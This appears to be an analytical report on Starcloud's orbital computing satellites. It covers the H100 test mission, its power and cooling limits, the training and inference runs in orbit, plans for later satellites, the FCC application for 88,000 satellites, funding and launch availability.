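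An H100 can draw 700 watts in its server version and 350 watts as a plug-in card. With either version, the satellite would have to charge a battery and then run the GPU in bursts.

The orbit also limits the power. NVIDIA's blog post before the launch pictured a Starcloud satellite in a dawn–dusk orbit, but the rideshare went to a different one. Sonik's *STARCLOUD-1*, another satellite-tracking page, gives an altitude of about 500 km and an orbit tilted 45.4 degrees to the equator. Starcloud-1 therefore spends up to 36 minutes of each 95-minute orbit in the Earth's shadow. If the H100 and the rest of its computer draw 500 watts, 80 watts of solar power would run them for about 9 minutes per orbit, or 15 minutes when there is no eclipse, which is at most a sixth of the time. The radio and steering also need some of that power.

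Johnston told Sequoia Capital that, for cooling, engineers submerged the entire motherboard, including the GPU and power electronics, in a material that melts as it heats up. Another interview, AI Outcomes' *Ep36 First GPU trains & inferences in space!* (2025), calls the material "phase-change wax."

A kilogram of ordinary paraffin wax absorbs about 200 kilojoules as it melts, while its temperature stays almost constant. A 9-minute run at 500 watts produces 270 kilojoules, enough to melt about 1.4 kg. When the GPU is off, the wax hardens again and its heat passes to the satellite's outer surface, which radiates it into space. The heat averages only about 80 watts over the orbit, and 0.2 square meters of good radiator at 27 °C can radiate that much. Submerging the whole board also cools the small parts that a fan would cool on Earth.

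The amount of wax limits how long a single run can last, and the solar panels limit how much the GPU can run in a day. Johnston said Starcloud can't run the system continuously. The company does not appear to have published the length of any run or the temperature of any chip.

Johnston said the satellite carries five Nvidia GPUs, of which the H100 is "the one that gets the press." An A6000, a GPU made for workstations, failed during the launch, according to The Next Web's *Starcloud raises $170M at a $1.1B valuation to build data centres*. Starcloud has not given a cause.

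### Training on Shakespeare

The first of the December results was a small language model trained on board. Starcloud used NanoGPT, a free program by OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy for training models of the same type as early versions of GPT. AI Outcomes calls the model a "Shakespeare LLM," so the training text was evidently Shakespeare.

During training, the model reads a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. The program compares the prediction with the real text and slightly adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error, then repeats this thousands of times.

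Starcloud has not published the size of its model or how long the training took. NanoGPT's standard Shakespeare exercise gives a good idea of the scale. It trains a model with about 10 million parameters to predict one character at a time, using about a million characters of text. Training takes about three minutes on an A100, the H100's predecessor. The model then writes lines that look like a play, with speakers' names and mostly real words, but make little sense.

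If Starcloud ran something like this, the job would have fit easily into one burst, since three minutes at 500 watts would melt less than half a kilogram of wax. NanoGPT can also reproduce a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, but that takes about four days on eight A100s. It would take months on one GPU that runs a sixth of the time.

The company's press release lists this as the first time anyone trained an AI model in space. That claim is too broad, because researchers at the University of Oxford reported in 2023 that they had trained a simple model on a satellite to recognize clouds. Starcloud's mission page has a narrower claim, that the company was the first to train a large language model in space. That seems right if a model that may have had only 10 million parameters counts as large.

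### Gemma or Gemini

Starcloud also ran a Google model trained on Earth. Starcloud's press release calls the model "a version of Gemini," and Johnston used almost the same words in a December 2025 interview with Murphy in *Forecast 2050*. Gemini is Google's main family of AI models, which outsiders normally can't download.

The model was Gemma, a family of smaller models that anyone can download, although Starcloud's page says "Gemini." The best evidence is a message quoted on the same page from Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, the laboratory that makes both. He congratulated Starcloud on the first contact from space "using our highly efficient open source Gemma models." NVIDIA had also written before the launch that Starcloud planned to run Gemma. Starcloud probably wrote "Gemini" because Google built Gemma with the same research and technology, but many readers will take the name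 to mean the much larger model behind Google's chatbot.

Starcloud has not said which Gemma model it used. The H100 has 80 GB of memory, enough for the largest Gemma model available at the time, which had 27 billion parameters and took up about 54 GB at two bytes per parameter.

The model's first message addressed the people of Earth as "a fascinating collection of blue and green." The message shows that the GPU, its memory and the satellite's radio worked well enough together to produce an answer and send it down. It is no evidence that the model had seen the Earth, because the model would write the same kind of thing on the ground.

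### Fine-tuning and radar images

Starcloud's press release also lists the first fine-tuning in orbit. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. An operator could use it to teach a model to recognize a new type of ship without sending all the example images to the ground. Fine-tuning takes more memory than running the model because the GPU also has to store the corrections to the parameters. With the usual method, 80 GB is enough for about 5 billion parameters, although methods that train only a small set of added parameters work for larger models. Starcloud has not identified the model or the examples, or reported whether the model improved.

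By March 2026, the satellite was also processing images for Capella Space, a radar satellite company, according to The Next Web. Radar satellites send out radio pulses and build images from the echoes, so they work at night and through clouds. Johnston told Sequoia Capital that such a satellite may collect 5 gigabytes of data per second but send down only 1 gigabit per second, a fortieth as much, while it is above a ground station.

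That is a good reason to process radar data in orbit, but it is unclear how Capella's data reached Starcloud-1. If Starcloud sent it up from the ground, the test showed that the GPU can analyze radar images, but it didn't save any time or downlink capacity. The Next Web calls the work the first commercial use of the satellite, and Johnston said Starcloud-1 was also running jobs for military customers. But Starcloud's press release says its second satellite will be the first to run commercial work for customers, so these jobs may have been trials.

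### The claim of 100 times more computing

Before the launch, NVIDIA wrote that Starcloud-1 would have 100 times the GPU computing power of any earlier space mission, and Starcloud repeated the figure in March. Neither company named the computer used for comparison. The mission page now says only that the satellite has "vastly more" computing power.

The likeliest basis for comparison is one of Nvidia's Jetson modules. The server version of the H100 has a peak rate of about 3.96 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity, so the answer depends on which Jetson it is:

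| Jetson module | Peak rate, in quadrillions of 8-bit operations per second | H100's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Orin Nano (original rating) | 0.04 | 99 times |
| Orin NX | 0.10 | 40 times |
| AGX Orin | 0.275 | 14 times |

The claim therefore holds against the smallest Orin but not the largest, and "up to 100 times" would be easier to defend. Planet's Pelican-4, which carries a Jetson Orin of unspecified type, was already in orbit when Starcloud-1 launched. A Hewlett Packard Enterprise server with GPUs had gone to the International Space Station in 2021.

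These are also peak rates, and Starcloud-1 can reach its peak only in bursts. By the power estimate above, the largest Orin could run most of the time on the same 80 watts and do roughly as much 8-bit arithmetic in a day as the H100. The H100's advantage is its larger, much faster memory, which lets it run larger models and answer sooner. Johnston seems to agree that it was an odd choice for such a small satellite. Blackridge Research's *Starcloud Raises $170 Million Series A to Build Data Centers in Space* quotes his remark to TechCrunch: "An H100 is probably not the best chip for space, to be honest." Starcloud chose it to prove that the most advanced chips from ordinary data centers could work in space.

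### Radiation and reliability

Starcloud tested its hardware in particle beams as well as in orbit. Johnston told Sequoia Capital that the team made two visits to a proton accelerator in Knoxville, Tennessee, and one to a heavy-ion accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory, where a day in the beam can simulate five years of radiation. The Brookhaven test is especially relevant to latch-up, a risk that Google's proton test could only partly cover. But Starcloud keeps its results secret as part of its "core IP."

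A few months after the first message, Johnston said the H100 in orbit had not yet had a problem that required a restart. The weaker parts were the power delivery and the solid-state drives. The trouble with the drives is consistent with the beam tests, in which drives hung or failed permanently.

The lack of restarts is limited evidence that the H100 can withstand radiation in orbit. Google's proton test implied that one of its TPUs would crash about once in 33 years in orbit. If the H100 is about as resistant to radiation and runs a sixth of the time, a crash in its first few months would be unlikely. A restart count also misses silent errors.

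Johnston thinks most silent errors don't matter. A chatbot asked twice for a poem about space will write two different poems of the same quality, so one flipped bit just produces another poem. This is reasonable for a brief error in a chatbot's answer. It is less convincing when a model looks for a ship in a radar image, because there is only one correct answer. It is also less convincing for an error in a stored parameter, which can affect every answer until the operator reloads the model.

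Permanent failures matter more to Starcloud's business. Johnston said that if chips failed even 10% more often in space than on Earth, the extra cost would basically wipe out the energy savings. One H100 is too small a sample to show whether they do. Forethought puts the failure rate for GPUs on the ground at about 9% a year, so a single GPU there has about a 91% chance of surviving its first year. A 10% increase would raise the failure rate to about 9.9%, and detecting that difference would take a year of data from thousands of GPUs.

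Starcloud-1's orbit is a harder test of the hardware in some ways, and an easier one in others, than the dawn–dusk orbits Starcloud plans to use. The satellite has orbited the Earth about 6,000 times, usually passing through its shadow, so its parts have warmed and cooled far more often than they would in near-constant sunlight. But it stays away from the poles, where the Earth's magnetic field lets in more cosmic rays and particles from solar storms. A satellite in a dawn–dusk orbit passes near both poles every time it circles the Earth.

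### The satellite after a year

Starcloud-1 was still transmitting a year after launch. SatNOGS listed it as operational in May 2026, and Sonik's volunteers received data from it on 7 November. Orbital data on the two sites show that it sank about 5 km between May and November, as thin air at that height slowed it.

The signals show that the satellite has power and a working radio, but not whether the H100 still runs. In August, Payload's *Starcloud Announces $250M Series A Extension* described Starcloud as the only company known to operate an H100 in orbit. Starcloud does not appear to have published a more recent report on the chip.

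Outsiders have little evidence with which to check Starcloud's claims. The Next Web's *Starcloud raised $250mn to buy rockets it cannot yet book* notes that nobody has independently verified the company's list of firsts. Karpathy and Hassabis both publicly congratulated Starcloud, which makes it hard to doubt that the models ran, but neither published any measurements.

The cost of the mission is a very poor guide to the cost of a working data center. If Starcloud spent the whole $3 million on the satellite, it paid about $37,000 per watt of power. Johnston puts the cost of a new data center on Earth at $15 to $20 per watt, not counting the chips. A prototype will always compare badly on this measure. Johnston himself says in McKinsey's *The case for data centers in space* that computing in orbit is generally more expensive today, largely because of launch costs.

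### What Starcloud changed

The biggest change in Starcloud's next satellite is the cooling. Wax can only store heat for later, so a satellite that computes all the time needs a radiator large enough to shed heat as fast as the chips produce it. Starcloud designed custom metal heatsinks beside the GPUs and a liquid loop that carries the heat to a radiator that unfolds in orbit. Johnston said the engineers spend about 70% of their time on heat and the rest on chip reliability.

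The engineers also have to consider that running the chips hotter allows a smaller radiator but shortens the chips' life. Johnston mentioned heat pumps as a way around this, since they could take liquid from the chips at 60 °C and run the radiator at 100 °C. Each square meter of radiator would then shed over 50% more heat. But even a perfect heat pump would use 12 watts of electricity for every 100 watts of heat it removed from the chips, and a real one would use more.

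Payload lists two other design questions, which are where to put the radiation shielding and how to protect the hardware during launch. Starcloud has good reason to worry about launch after losing the A6000. Payload also reports that Nvidia is using Starcloud's experience with the H100 in its work on Space-1.

Starcloud has tested the new cooling system in vacuum chambers on the ground. Starcloud-1 could not test it in orbit because the satellite has neither the pumped loop nor the unfolding radiator.

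## Starcloud's next satellites and the November 2026 date

Starcloud launched nothing in November 2026, and it appears never to have named that month as a launch date. The date seems to come from a mix-up over its first satellite.

Starcloud-1 carried an Nvidia H100 into orbit on 2 November 2025. In October, Nvidia had written on its blog that the launch was "planned for November," and AIAA's *Powerful NVIDIA Chip to Make Orbital Debut Next Month* (2025) repeated this on 24 October. On 17 March 2026, the day after Nvidia's GTC announcement, the news site NewsBytes wrote that Starcloud-1 would launch "this November" with Nvidia's new module. The satellite had already been in orbit for four months, and the module, Space-1, had no release date.

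The blog post is the most likely cause of the error. Nvidia gave the month without a year, so a writer researching the six companies in March could easily have mistaken an old plan for a current one.

A November launch would have been more believable for Starcloud-2, the company's second satellite. Trend Hunter's *Starcloud Raises $170m for Its Starcloud-2 Satellite* (2026) and Particle.news' *Starcloud Raises $170 Million at $1.1 Billion Valuation for Orbital Data Centers* both gave October 2026. In SpaceNews' interview *Starclouds path to 88,000 computing satellites*, chief executive Philip Johnston said the launch would be "in eight months". He was speaking at an event on 30 April, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Opportunities for On-Orbit Computing*, so eight months would have ended around New Year.

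The launch date then slipped. In May, Johnston told McKinsey that the next satellite would launch "in about a year." By August, Starcloud had booked two Starcloud-2 satellites on rideshare launches in 2027, The Next Web reported.

Starcloud does not appear to have explained the delay. The radiator may have been one cause, since engineers were still testing it in April, and the launch schedule may have been another. The October date would fit Transporter-18, the 1 October rideshare that carried Google's test satellite. SpaceX flies rideshares to sun-synchronous orbits only a few times a year, so a satellite that misses one may wait months for the next.

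### Starcloud-2

| Project | Weight | Power | Target date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starcloud-2 (two satellites) | 450 kg each | 8 kW each | 2027 | Booked on rideshares |
| SC-1, a payload for lunar orbit | – | – | 2028 | Agreement signed with Firefly |
| First flight of Space-1 | – | – | Late 2028 | A hope; the module was still unbuilt in August |
| Starcloud-3 | 3 metric tons | 200 kW | 2028 to 2030 | One chassis welded; needs Starship |

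Each Starcloud-2 should generate about 8 kilowatts, according to SpaceNews' *Starcloud achieves unicorn status with $170 million raise for orbital data centers*. Johnston gave McKinsey rounder figures of 10 kilowatts for the next satellite and 1 kilowatt for the first. The 1-kilowatt figure is consistent with the earlier estimate of 80 watts of solar power for Starcloud-1 if its electronics draw a kilowatt in short bursts.

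Sacra's *Starcloud* (2026), an investor research page, describes a dawn–dusk orbit in which the solar panels would work more than 95% of the time, a realistic figure for that orbit.

The satellite will carry several GPUs, including an Nvidia Blackwell chip, along with an Amazon Web Services (AWS) server blade and a bitcoin miner, The American Bazaar reports. Particle.news says the Nvidia chip is a B200. Blackwell is the generation between the H100's and Rubin. Before the first launch, Johnston expected Blackwell to improve performance by up to ten times, according to NVIDIA. The gain in peak ratings for a single chip is smaller, at about 2.3 times the H100's rate with 8-bit numbers, or 4.5 times if the B200 uses 4-bit numbers and the H100 uses 8-bit ones.

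Nvidia's standard server with eight B200s draws up to 14.3 kilowatts. At that rate, 8 kilowatts would run about four B200s, with a little left for the rest of the satellite.

Bitcoin mining suits a satellite. The miner repeats one simple calculation on 80 bytes of data until it finds a number that meets the network's conditions, so it hardly uses the downlink. If a particle causes an error, the miner usually loses only one attempt.

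The main engineering test is the radiator, which SpaceNews describes as the largest fold-out radiator any company has sent to space for commercial use. Johnston said in April that it weighed about a tenth as much per watt of heat as the International Space Station's radiators and cost about a hundredth as much. At the weight per watt that Forethought estimates for the station's radiators, 8 kilowatts of heat would require 615 kg of radiator, more than the whole satellite weighs. If Johnston's weight figure proves accurate in orbit, about 62 kg would be enough.

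In May, Starcloud agreed to buy more than 50 of SpaceX's small Starlink laser terminals for more than 25 spacecraft, according to The Next Web. The links can carry up to 25 gigabits per second, ten times the rate of Axiom's nodes. Two Starcloud-2 satellites need far fewer terminals, so Starcloud evidently expects to build more Starcloud-2s or use the terminals on later satellites.

### Who will pay for it

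Johnston said that Starcloud-2 would be the company's first satellite to earn more than it costs to design, build and launch. Much of that income would come from hosted payloads, which are customers' equipment that uses the satellite's power and communications. Johnston told SpaceNews in March that the hosted payloads already covered the cost of development. Starcloud has not published the contracts or their prices, so outsiders can't check this.

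The American military and companies with Earth observation satellites are the most important early customers. Johnston said Starcloud could charge them 100 or even 1,000 times the usual price for an hour of GPU time. At $2 an hour, the ground price used earlier, four GPUs working all year would earn about $70,000. At 100 times that price, they would earn $7 million, which might pay for a small satellite. The satellite's finances therefore depend on customers who need their data processed in orbit, and are little evidence of whether Starcloud could compete for ordinary AI work.

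Crusoe, a company that builds data centers and rents out computing, plans to reach ordinary cloud customers too. AI Magazine (2026) reported that the satellite then due in 2026 would host a Crusoe Cloud module that let customers run AI in space. According to Sacra, Crusoe would handle customers and billing, and planned to offer limited GPU capacity in early 2027. It can meet that date only if the rideshare launches early in the year.

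Johnston also described a much larger agreement, to provide Crusoe with 10 gigawatts of power in orbit from the early 2030s. That would take 50,000 satellites of the next type, Starcloud-3. Johnston did not say what Crusoe would have to pay, or whether it could withdraw.

### Starcloud-3

Starcloud-3 is the satellite Starcloud wants to mass-produce. Johnston described it to SpaceNews as "solar panels, radiators, chips and two optical terminals." It would send data by laser to other companies' broadband satellites, which would relay the data to the ground.

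This is a change from the idea Nvidia publicized in 2025, a single 5-gigawatt data center with solar and cooling panels about 4 km long and 4 km wide. Separate satellites are far easier to launch, and the failure of one affects only a small part of the whole, but they are poorly suited to training large models. Johnston said in April that Starcloud wouldn't train models in space "anytime soon" because that would require docking the parts of a large structure together. He also expected training to make up less than 1% of AI work within five years, a forecast that favors Starcloud's plan to sell only inference.

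Suitable jobs would include writing code, office work and customer service, where a delay of more than 50 milliseconds does little harm. Customers could rent Starcloud's GPUs by the hour, or choose and install their own chips before launch and have Starcloud supply power, cooling and communications.

Weight is the hardest part of the design. Starcloud-2 works out at 56 kg per kilowatt, within Turyshev's estimate of 34 to 59 for a complete orbital data center. Starcloud-3 would have to get down to 15. If its radiator shed heat at the rate Johnston claims, it would weigh about 1.5 tons, half the satellite's weight. A computer like Kyber Galaxy would add about half a ton. That would leave one ton for the structure, the lasers and up to 1,020 square meters of solar panels, or about a kilogram per square meter of panel. That would be very light, although a hotter radiator would save some weight.

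Whether Starcloud can compete on price also depends on the weight. Johnston told McKinsey that the infrastructure for a megawatt of computing would cost less than $5 million in space, compared with $12 million to $15 million on the ground in the United States. The lower figure presumably excludes launch costs. A megawatt of Starcloud-3 satellites would weigh 15 tons, and launching them at Johnston's target price of $500 per kilogram would cost $7.5 million, bringing the total to $12.5 million, close to the cost on the ground. At the low end of Turyshev's range, launch alone would cost $17 million.

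Free sunlight would give Starcloud an advantage in running costs. But its satellites would last about five years, while a building on Earth can house several generations of chips.

Starcloud needs Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, to launch the satellites at close to that price. Johnston expects one Starship to carry about 50 of them, which would together weigh 150 tons and provide 10 megawatts. In March, Johnston hoped to start in the second half of 2028. By the end of April, the estimate was "probably 2029 or 2030," even though Starcloud had already welded the first chassis. The company expects to wait 18 to 24 months after SpaceX begins using Starship for its own Starlink satellites.

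### A payload for the Moon and the first Space-1

*Starcloud's AI computing payload will get a ride to lunar orbit* (Boyle, 2026) reported on 30 September 2026 that a Starcloud prototype data center called SC-1 would travel to the Moon in 2028 aboard Elytra, a spacecraft made by Firefly Aerospace. SC-1 is easily confused with Starcloud-1, the satellite already orbiting the Earth.

Starcloud is a customer on this mission, and Firefly Aerospace provides the spacecraft. Firefly also plans to use an Nvidia Jetson in lunar orbit to process images for its own lunar imaging service. There is more reason to process data on board there than in low Earth orbit. The Moon is about 384,000 km away, and a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance, so a lunar spacecraft needs a much larger antenna or more power to send data at the same speed.

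The mission will also be a harder radiation test, because Earth's magnetic field will not shield the chips from cosmic rays. But the mission is planned as one payload on another company's spacecraft, so it won't show whether Starcloud can build satellites cheaply in large numbers.

Starcloud also hopes to fly Nvidia's Space-1 module in late 2028. In StorageNewsletter's *Starcloud Raises $250 Million at $2.3 Billion Valuation to Scale AI* (2026), an edited version of the company's August press release, Starcloud offers its satellites as an "early flight platform" for the module. Neither company had built one by then.

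It is unclear which satellite would carry the Space-1 module. Starcloud-3 would have ample power but may not fly until 2029 or 2030. Starcloud-2 could fly sooner, but its 8 kilowatts would fall short of the 9 to 13 kilowatts estimated earlier for a Space-1 with four GPUs. Starcloud could run the module below full power, fly fewer GPUs or build a larger version of Starcloud-2. Nvidia's removal of Space-1 from its product page also makes it less certain that the module will fly, and Starcloud may fly the NVL4-class version of Kyber Galaxy instead.

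### The application for 88,000 satellites

Starcloud has asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to operate up to 88,000 satellites. The FCC accepted the application for filing, as ISS Tracker's *Starcloud files plans for 88,000-satellite constellation* correctly reported. Advanced Television's *Starcloud wants 88,000 satellites* (2026) said that the FCC "accepted the scheme" on 13 March, which could wrongly suggest that it had approved the constellation.

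That step only opens the review. For example, when FCC (2026) accepted SpaceX's application for up to a million data center satellites, it invited comments and set deadlines for objections and replies. Johnston called the FCC "incredibly supportive" in April, but it had not approved Starcloud's application by August and does not appear to have done so since.

The application covers a range of low Earth orbits. Johnston told McKinsey that Starcloud uses the dawn–dusk orbit, which would explain why it needs many heights. Satellites at the same height in a dawn–dusk orbit follow nearly the same ring around the Earth. At 600 km the ring is about 44,000 km long, so 88,000 satellites in it would be half a kilometer apart. If they were spread over 50 heights, they would be about 25 km apart within each ring.

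Starcloud wrote in its filing that the network would communicate mainly by laser and use radio "strictly as a backup," so its radio needs are modest for a constellation of this size. It asked the FCC to waive some of the usual rules for this limited use. The FCC licenses radio transmissions, not lasers, but it also considers how an operator will avoid collisions and dispose of its satellites.

Those issues worry outside groups more than the radio links do. Secure World Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that works on the sustainable use of space, told the FCC on 10 April that the recent applications for orbital data centers represented "a qualitative shift" in the scale of constellations. It had raised the same concerns about similar applications. Each new constellation adds traffic that the others must avoid, so reviewing applications one at a time could understate the total risk.

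The American Astronomical Society (2026) submitted comments three days later. Astronomers have long complained that satellites leave bright streaks in telescope images, and Starcloud-3 would have solar panels the size of several tennis courts. In a dawn–dusk orbit at 600 km, such a satellite would be below the horizon around midnight for most observers. But it would be above the horizon and in full sunlight for up to about an hour and a half after sunset and before sunrise, when astronomers look for asteroids that approach from the Sun's direction.

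Disposing of the satellites is another problem at this scale. They are supposed to burn up in the atmosphere after about five years. To maintain a fleet of 88,000, Starcloud would have to replace 17,600 a year, so 48 satellites weighing a total of about 145 tons would burn up every day. Scientists are still studying how the metal particles from burning satellites affect the ozone layer.

Companies have a reason to apply for more satellites than they expect to launch. Johnston told Sequoia Capital that orbital positions are currently first come, first served, and that early applicants could gain positions to trade later. The number in Starcloud's application is therefore best read as a reservation, like the 20,000 satellites Cowboy Space requested.

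### From 16 kilowatts to 20 gigawatts

Starcloud says the full constellation would provide 20 gigawatts of computing. Divided among 88,000 satellites, that is about 227 kilowatts each. At Starcloud-3's planned 200 kilowatts, the total would be 17.6 gigawatts, so Starcloud is either rounding up or assuming that later satellites will be more powerful.

The two satellites booked for 2027 will have a combined 16 kilowatts of power. Starcloud's goal is 1.25 million times that amount. At 50 satellites per rocket, launching the whole constellation once would take 1,760 Starship flights.

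Johnston has said that Starcloud intends to build 100 satellites a week. At that rate, it would add only about 1 gigawatt a year and take 17 years to build 88,000 satellites. With a life of five years each, the first satellites would wear out long before then, and the fleet would stop growing at 26,000, or about 5 gigawatts. To sustain 88,000, Starcloud would have to build almost 340 a week and launch them on nearly one Starship a day.

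SpaceNews reported a long-term plan to launch hundreds of satellites a month and add tens of gigawatts a year. Those figures are inconsistent if each satellite has 200 kilowatts, because launching a few hundred a month would add about one gigawatt a year, and launching 900 a month would add about two gigawatts.

The FCC has traditionally required operators to launch half of an approved constellation within six years and the rest within nine. At 100 satellites a week, Starcloud would launch about 31,000 in six years, short of the 44,000 required. It would need a faster production line, a smaller constellation or an exception to the rule.

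Starcloud had 25 employees in August, according to The Next Web. It is setting up production in a building of about 9,300 square meters in Woodinville, Washington. In March, SpaceNews reported a third of that floor area for the company's planned Woodinville site.

The chips would cost much more than the building. If every satellite had 72 GPUs, like Kyber Galaxy, building 100 satellites a week would take 7,200 GPUs. At $30,000 each, roughly the price of an H100, they would cost $216 million a week. All the money Starcloud has raised would pay for about two weeks of GPUs, so it almost has to let customers supply their own chips, as it plans to do.

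### The funding rounds of March and August

Starcloud had raised about $34 million before 2026, according to Sacra. Its early backers included In-Q-Tel, which invests on behalf of American intelligence agencies, and the startup accelerator Y Combinator.

On 30 March 2026, two weeks after Nvidia's GTC announcement, Starcloud said it had raised $170 million at a valuation of $1.1 billion. The venture capital firms Benchmark and EQT Ventures led the round. EQT Ventures' parent company owns more than 70 data centers on Earth, so it has experience in the business Starcloud hopes to compete with. Starcloud reached a billion-dollar valuation 17 months after finishing Y Combinator's program, faster than any other company in the program's history.

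In August Starcloud raised another $250 million at a valuation of $2.3 billion, bringing the total raised to $450 million. The investment firm Manhattan West led the round, and Nvidia and the networking equipment maker Cisco invested for the first time. The money is for factories, engineering work with Nvidia and future launches.

Starcloud's valuation more than doubled in five months, even though it launched no satellites in that period and the launch date for its second one moved into 2027. Investors were evidently paying for the chance of a very large business in the 2030s. The Next Web reports that in June Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, dismissed data centers in space as a bet on the AI race rather than a business.

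### Nvidia as supplier and shareholder

Nvidia invested $25 million in Starcloud, according to one unnamed person who spoke to TechCrunch, but neither company has confirmed the amount. That would be a tenth of the August round and, at a valuation of $2.3 billion, would buy about 1.1% of Starcloud. The sum is small for Nvidia, which takes in that much revenue in an hour or less.

When Nvidia named Starcloud as a user of its platforms in March, it was already helping the startup through its Inception program, which provides technical support and doesn't take shares. Nvidia didn't invest in Starcloud until August, so in March it was promoting a customer. Since then it has also had a financial interest in Starcloud's success, which is a reason to treat its praise for the company with some caution.

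When a supplier invests in a customer, the customer may spend some of the money on the supplier's products, making demand for them look stronger than it is. Critics have raised this concern about Nvidia's much larger investments in AI companies on Earth. It hardly applies to Starcloud yet, because two Starcloud-2 satellites can power fewer than ten B200s, which would cost a small fraction of $25 million.

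Nvidia probably gains more from the information. Johnston told TechCrunch that Nvidia invested because of the data from Starcloud-1 and had examined the technology more thoroughly than any venture capital firm. Johnston has an obvious interest in telling investors this. Still, Nvidia knows its own chips better than anyone, and it invested after seeing the flight data. Starcloud keeps most of the results secret, so for everyone else the investment is indirect evidence at best.

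The investment also doesn't give Starcloud exclusive use of Nvidia's technology. GeekWire reported in August that future Starcloud satellites would use Space-1. But SpaceX plans to fly the much larger Kyber Galaxy in 2027, before Starcloud expects to launch either Space-1 or Starcloud-3. Nvidia can sell chips to both companies, so it doesn't need Starcloud to outcompete SpaceX.

Starcloud depends even more heavily on SpaceX, which will provide its laser terminals and, if all goes to plan, launch its satellites on Starship. The two companies also compete for the same customers. Johnston expects Starcloud's costs to be higher than SpaceX's but lower than those of the big cloud companies, which might then rent space on its satellites. His main selling point is that those companies could choose their own hardware. Some of them, including Google and Amazon, design their own AI chips, so Starcloud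 may one day have to offer room to competitors of Nvidia, which owns shares in Starcloud.

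## Launch capacity and cost

None of the six companies has a working rocket, so each has to buy its launches. A company with a heavy satellite or several satellites can buy an entire launch and choose the orbit. A company with one small satellite usually books a rideshare, either from the launch company or from an aggregator, a firm that buys room on a rocket in bulk and resells it. Rideshare customers pay by weight and have to accept the rocket's orbit. At SpaceX's 2025 rideshare list price of about $6,500 per kilogram, launching a 450-kg Starcloud-2 would cost about $2.9 million.

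### The end of Falcon 9 bookings

Much of this market depends on SpaceX's Falcon 9. The rocket launched 165 times in 2025 and delivered every payload to orbit, according to TechSpot's *SpaceX has stopped taking Falcon 9 bookings past 2028* (2026). Both that article and Dominik's *A New Era for Space Launch?* (2026) give the end of 2028 as the limit for bookings. Foust's *Coming to terms with the end of the Falcon 9* (2026) puts the cutoff for rideshares at late 2028 or early 2029. At a conference in Paris in September, executives said privately that buying a Falcon 9 for any commercial mission was already practically impossible.

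Starcloud's Philip Johnston has said that Falcon 9 is "scheduled to end in 2028," but SpaceX has not formally announced that. In its May 2026 share prospectus, the company wrote that Falcon 9 launches would decrease over time but that the rocket would remain important for NASA crews and national security payloads. Falcon 9 will probably still be flying in 2029, but not for customers like Starcloud.

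Some companies have bought whatever launch capacity they could get. Payload reported that Portal Space Systems, which builds maneuverable spacecraft, bought an entire Falcon 9 launch for a 2028 mission. Portal is selling the spare room through an aggregator, and Foust reported that ten of Kepler's satellites will be on board.

The cutoff is most serious for projects planned for 2029 or later. Sophia Space says its 2,500-tile array would fold to fit on a Falcon 9, but the company doesn't expect to operate arrays of that size until about 2030, when it probably won't be able to buy a Falcon 9 launch. Starcloud has rideshare bookings for 2027 but no known launch contract after that. If it can't book a SpaceX launch in 2029, Johnston said, "that will be challenging for us," according to The Next Web.

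### Starship after its first catch

SpaceX intends to replace Falcon 9 with Starship, which first reached orbit in September 2026 on a three-hour flight. *Baby, She's Back! SpaceX Catches a Starship From Orbit for First Time* (Boyle, 2026) describes the next flight, in November. The upper stage spent 22.5 hours in space and released 26 Starlink satellites. It then returned to Texas, where mechanical arms on the launch tower caught it. SpaceX had caught boosters this way before, but never an upper stage. It diverted this flight's booster to an offshore splashdown because of a fuel-system alarm.

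The catch matters because reuse would make Starship cheap. Suppose an upper stage and booster cost $100 million to build and carry 150 metric tons. The hardware would cost about $670 per kilogram of payload if they flew once and about $33 if they flew 20 times, before fuel and repairs. But SpaceX does not appear to have flown any upper stage twice. In August, Elon Musk expected the first reflight at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The condition of the heat shield will affect how much work each reflight takes. NASA's Space Shuttle was also reusable, but it needed months of work between flights.

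Even a reliable Starship may be hard to book. SpaceX needs it for its own Starlink and Starmind satellites and for NASA's Moon missions. Foust points out that the first version will have a slot-shaped door, which suits SpaceX's flat satellites but not most others. SpaceX has offered a version with a larger door, but its availability is unclear. SpaceX has also hinted at Starship rideshares, though the rocket is much larger than most small satellites need.

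### New Glenn, Vulcan and Neutron

The main American alternatives were in poor shape at the start of December 2026. Blue Origin's New Glenn exploded during a test in May and damaged its Florida launch site. Repairs have been slow, according to Washenko's *Blue Origin's New Glenn launch delay will continue into 2027* (2026). EconoTimes' *Blue Origin Targets January 2027 for Next New Glenn Flight, Reuters Reports* (2026) gives January 2027 as the new target for the next flight. Blue Origin wants an upgraded version to fly more than 100 times a year but has not said when.

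Vulcan belongs to United Launch Alliance (ULA), a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin. Its fifth launch, on 15 November, failed to put 40 of Amazon's internet satellites into orbit. Smith (2026), in *Vulcan’s Return-to-Flight Fails*, calls it the first total failure in ULA's history, although two earlier Vulcan flights had trouble with their solid rocket boosters. ULA found that too little propellant had reached the first-stage engines but was still looking for the root cause, according to Wall (2026), in *ULA traces Vulcan Centaur rocket failure to 'inadequate fuel supply'*. Vulcan and New Glenn use the same Blue Origin engine, so a fault in the engine itself could delay both. Vulcan has now been grounded three times, according to Aviation Week's *ULA’s Vulcan Rocket Is Grounded For Third Time* (2026), so customers may not be able to book it soon.

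Rocket Lab's Neutron has not flown, and its first flight has slipped into 2027. Even so, *Rocket Lab Q3 2026* (Boucher, 2026) reports that the company sold eight launches in one quarter for more than $515 million and has filled Neutron's schedule into the 2030s. The sales work out to about $64 million per launch, or $5,000 per kilogram if the rocket carries its maximum of 13 metric tons. That is almost 50% more than the public Falcon 9 price that Turyshev uses, which comes to about $3,400 per kilogram. Starcloud's plans depend on a price of $500 per kilogram.

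### SpaceX as supplier and competitor

SpaceX sells launches to satellite companies and is planning its own Starmind computing satellites. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Nvidia reveals an all-new Kyber Galaxy space data center AI system* that Starship will launch the first Starmind satellite, carrying Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy, in 2027.

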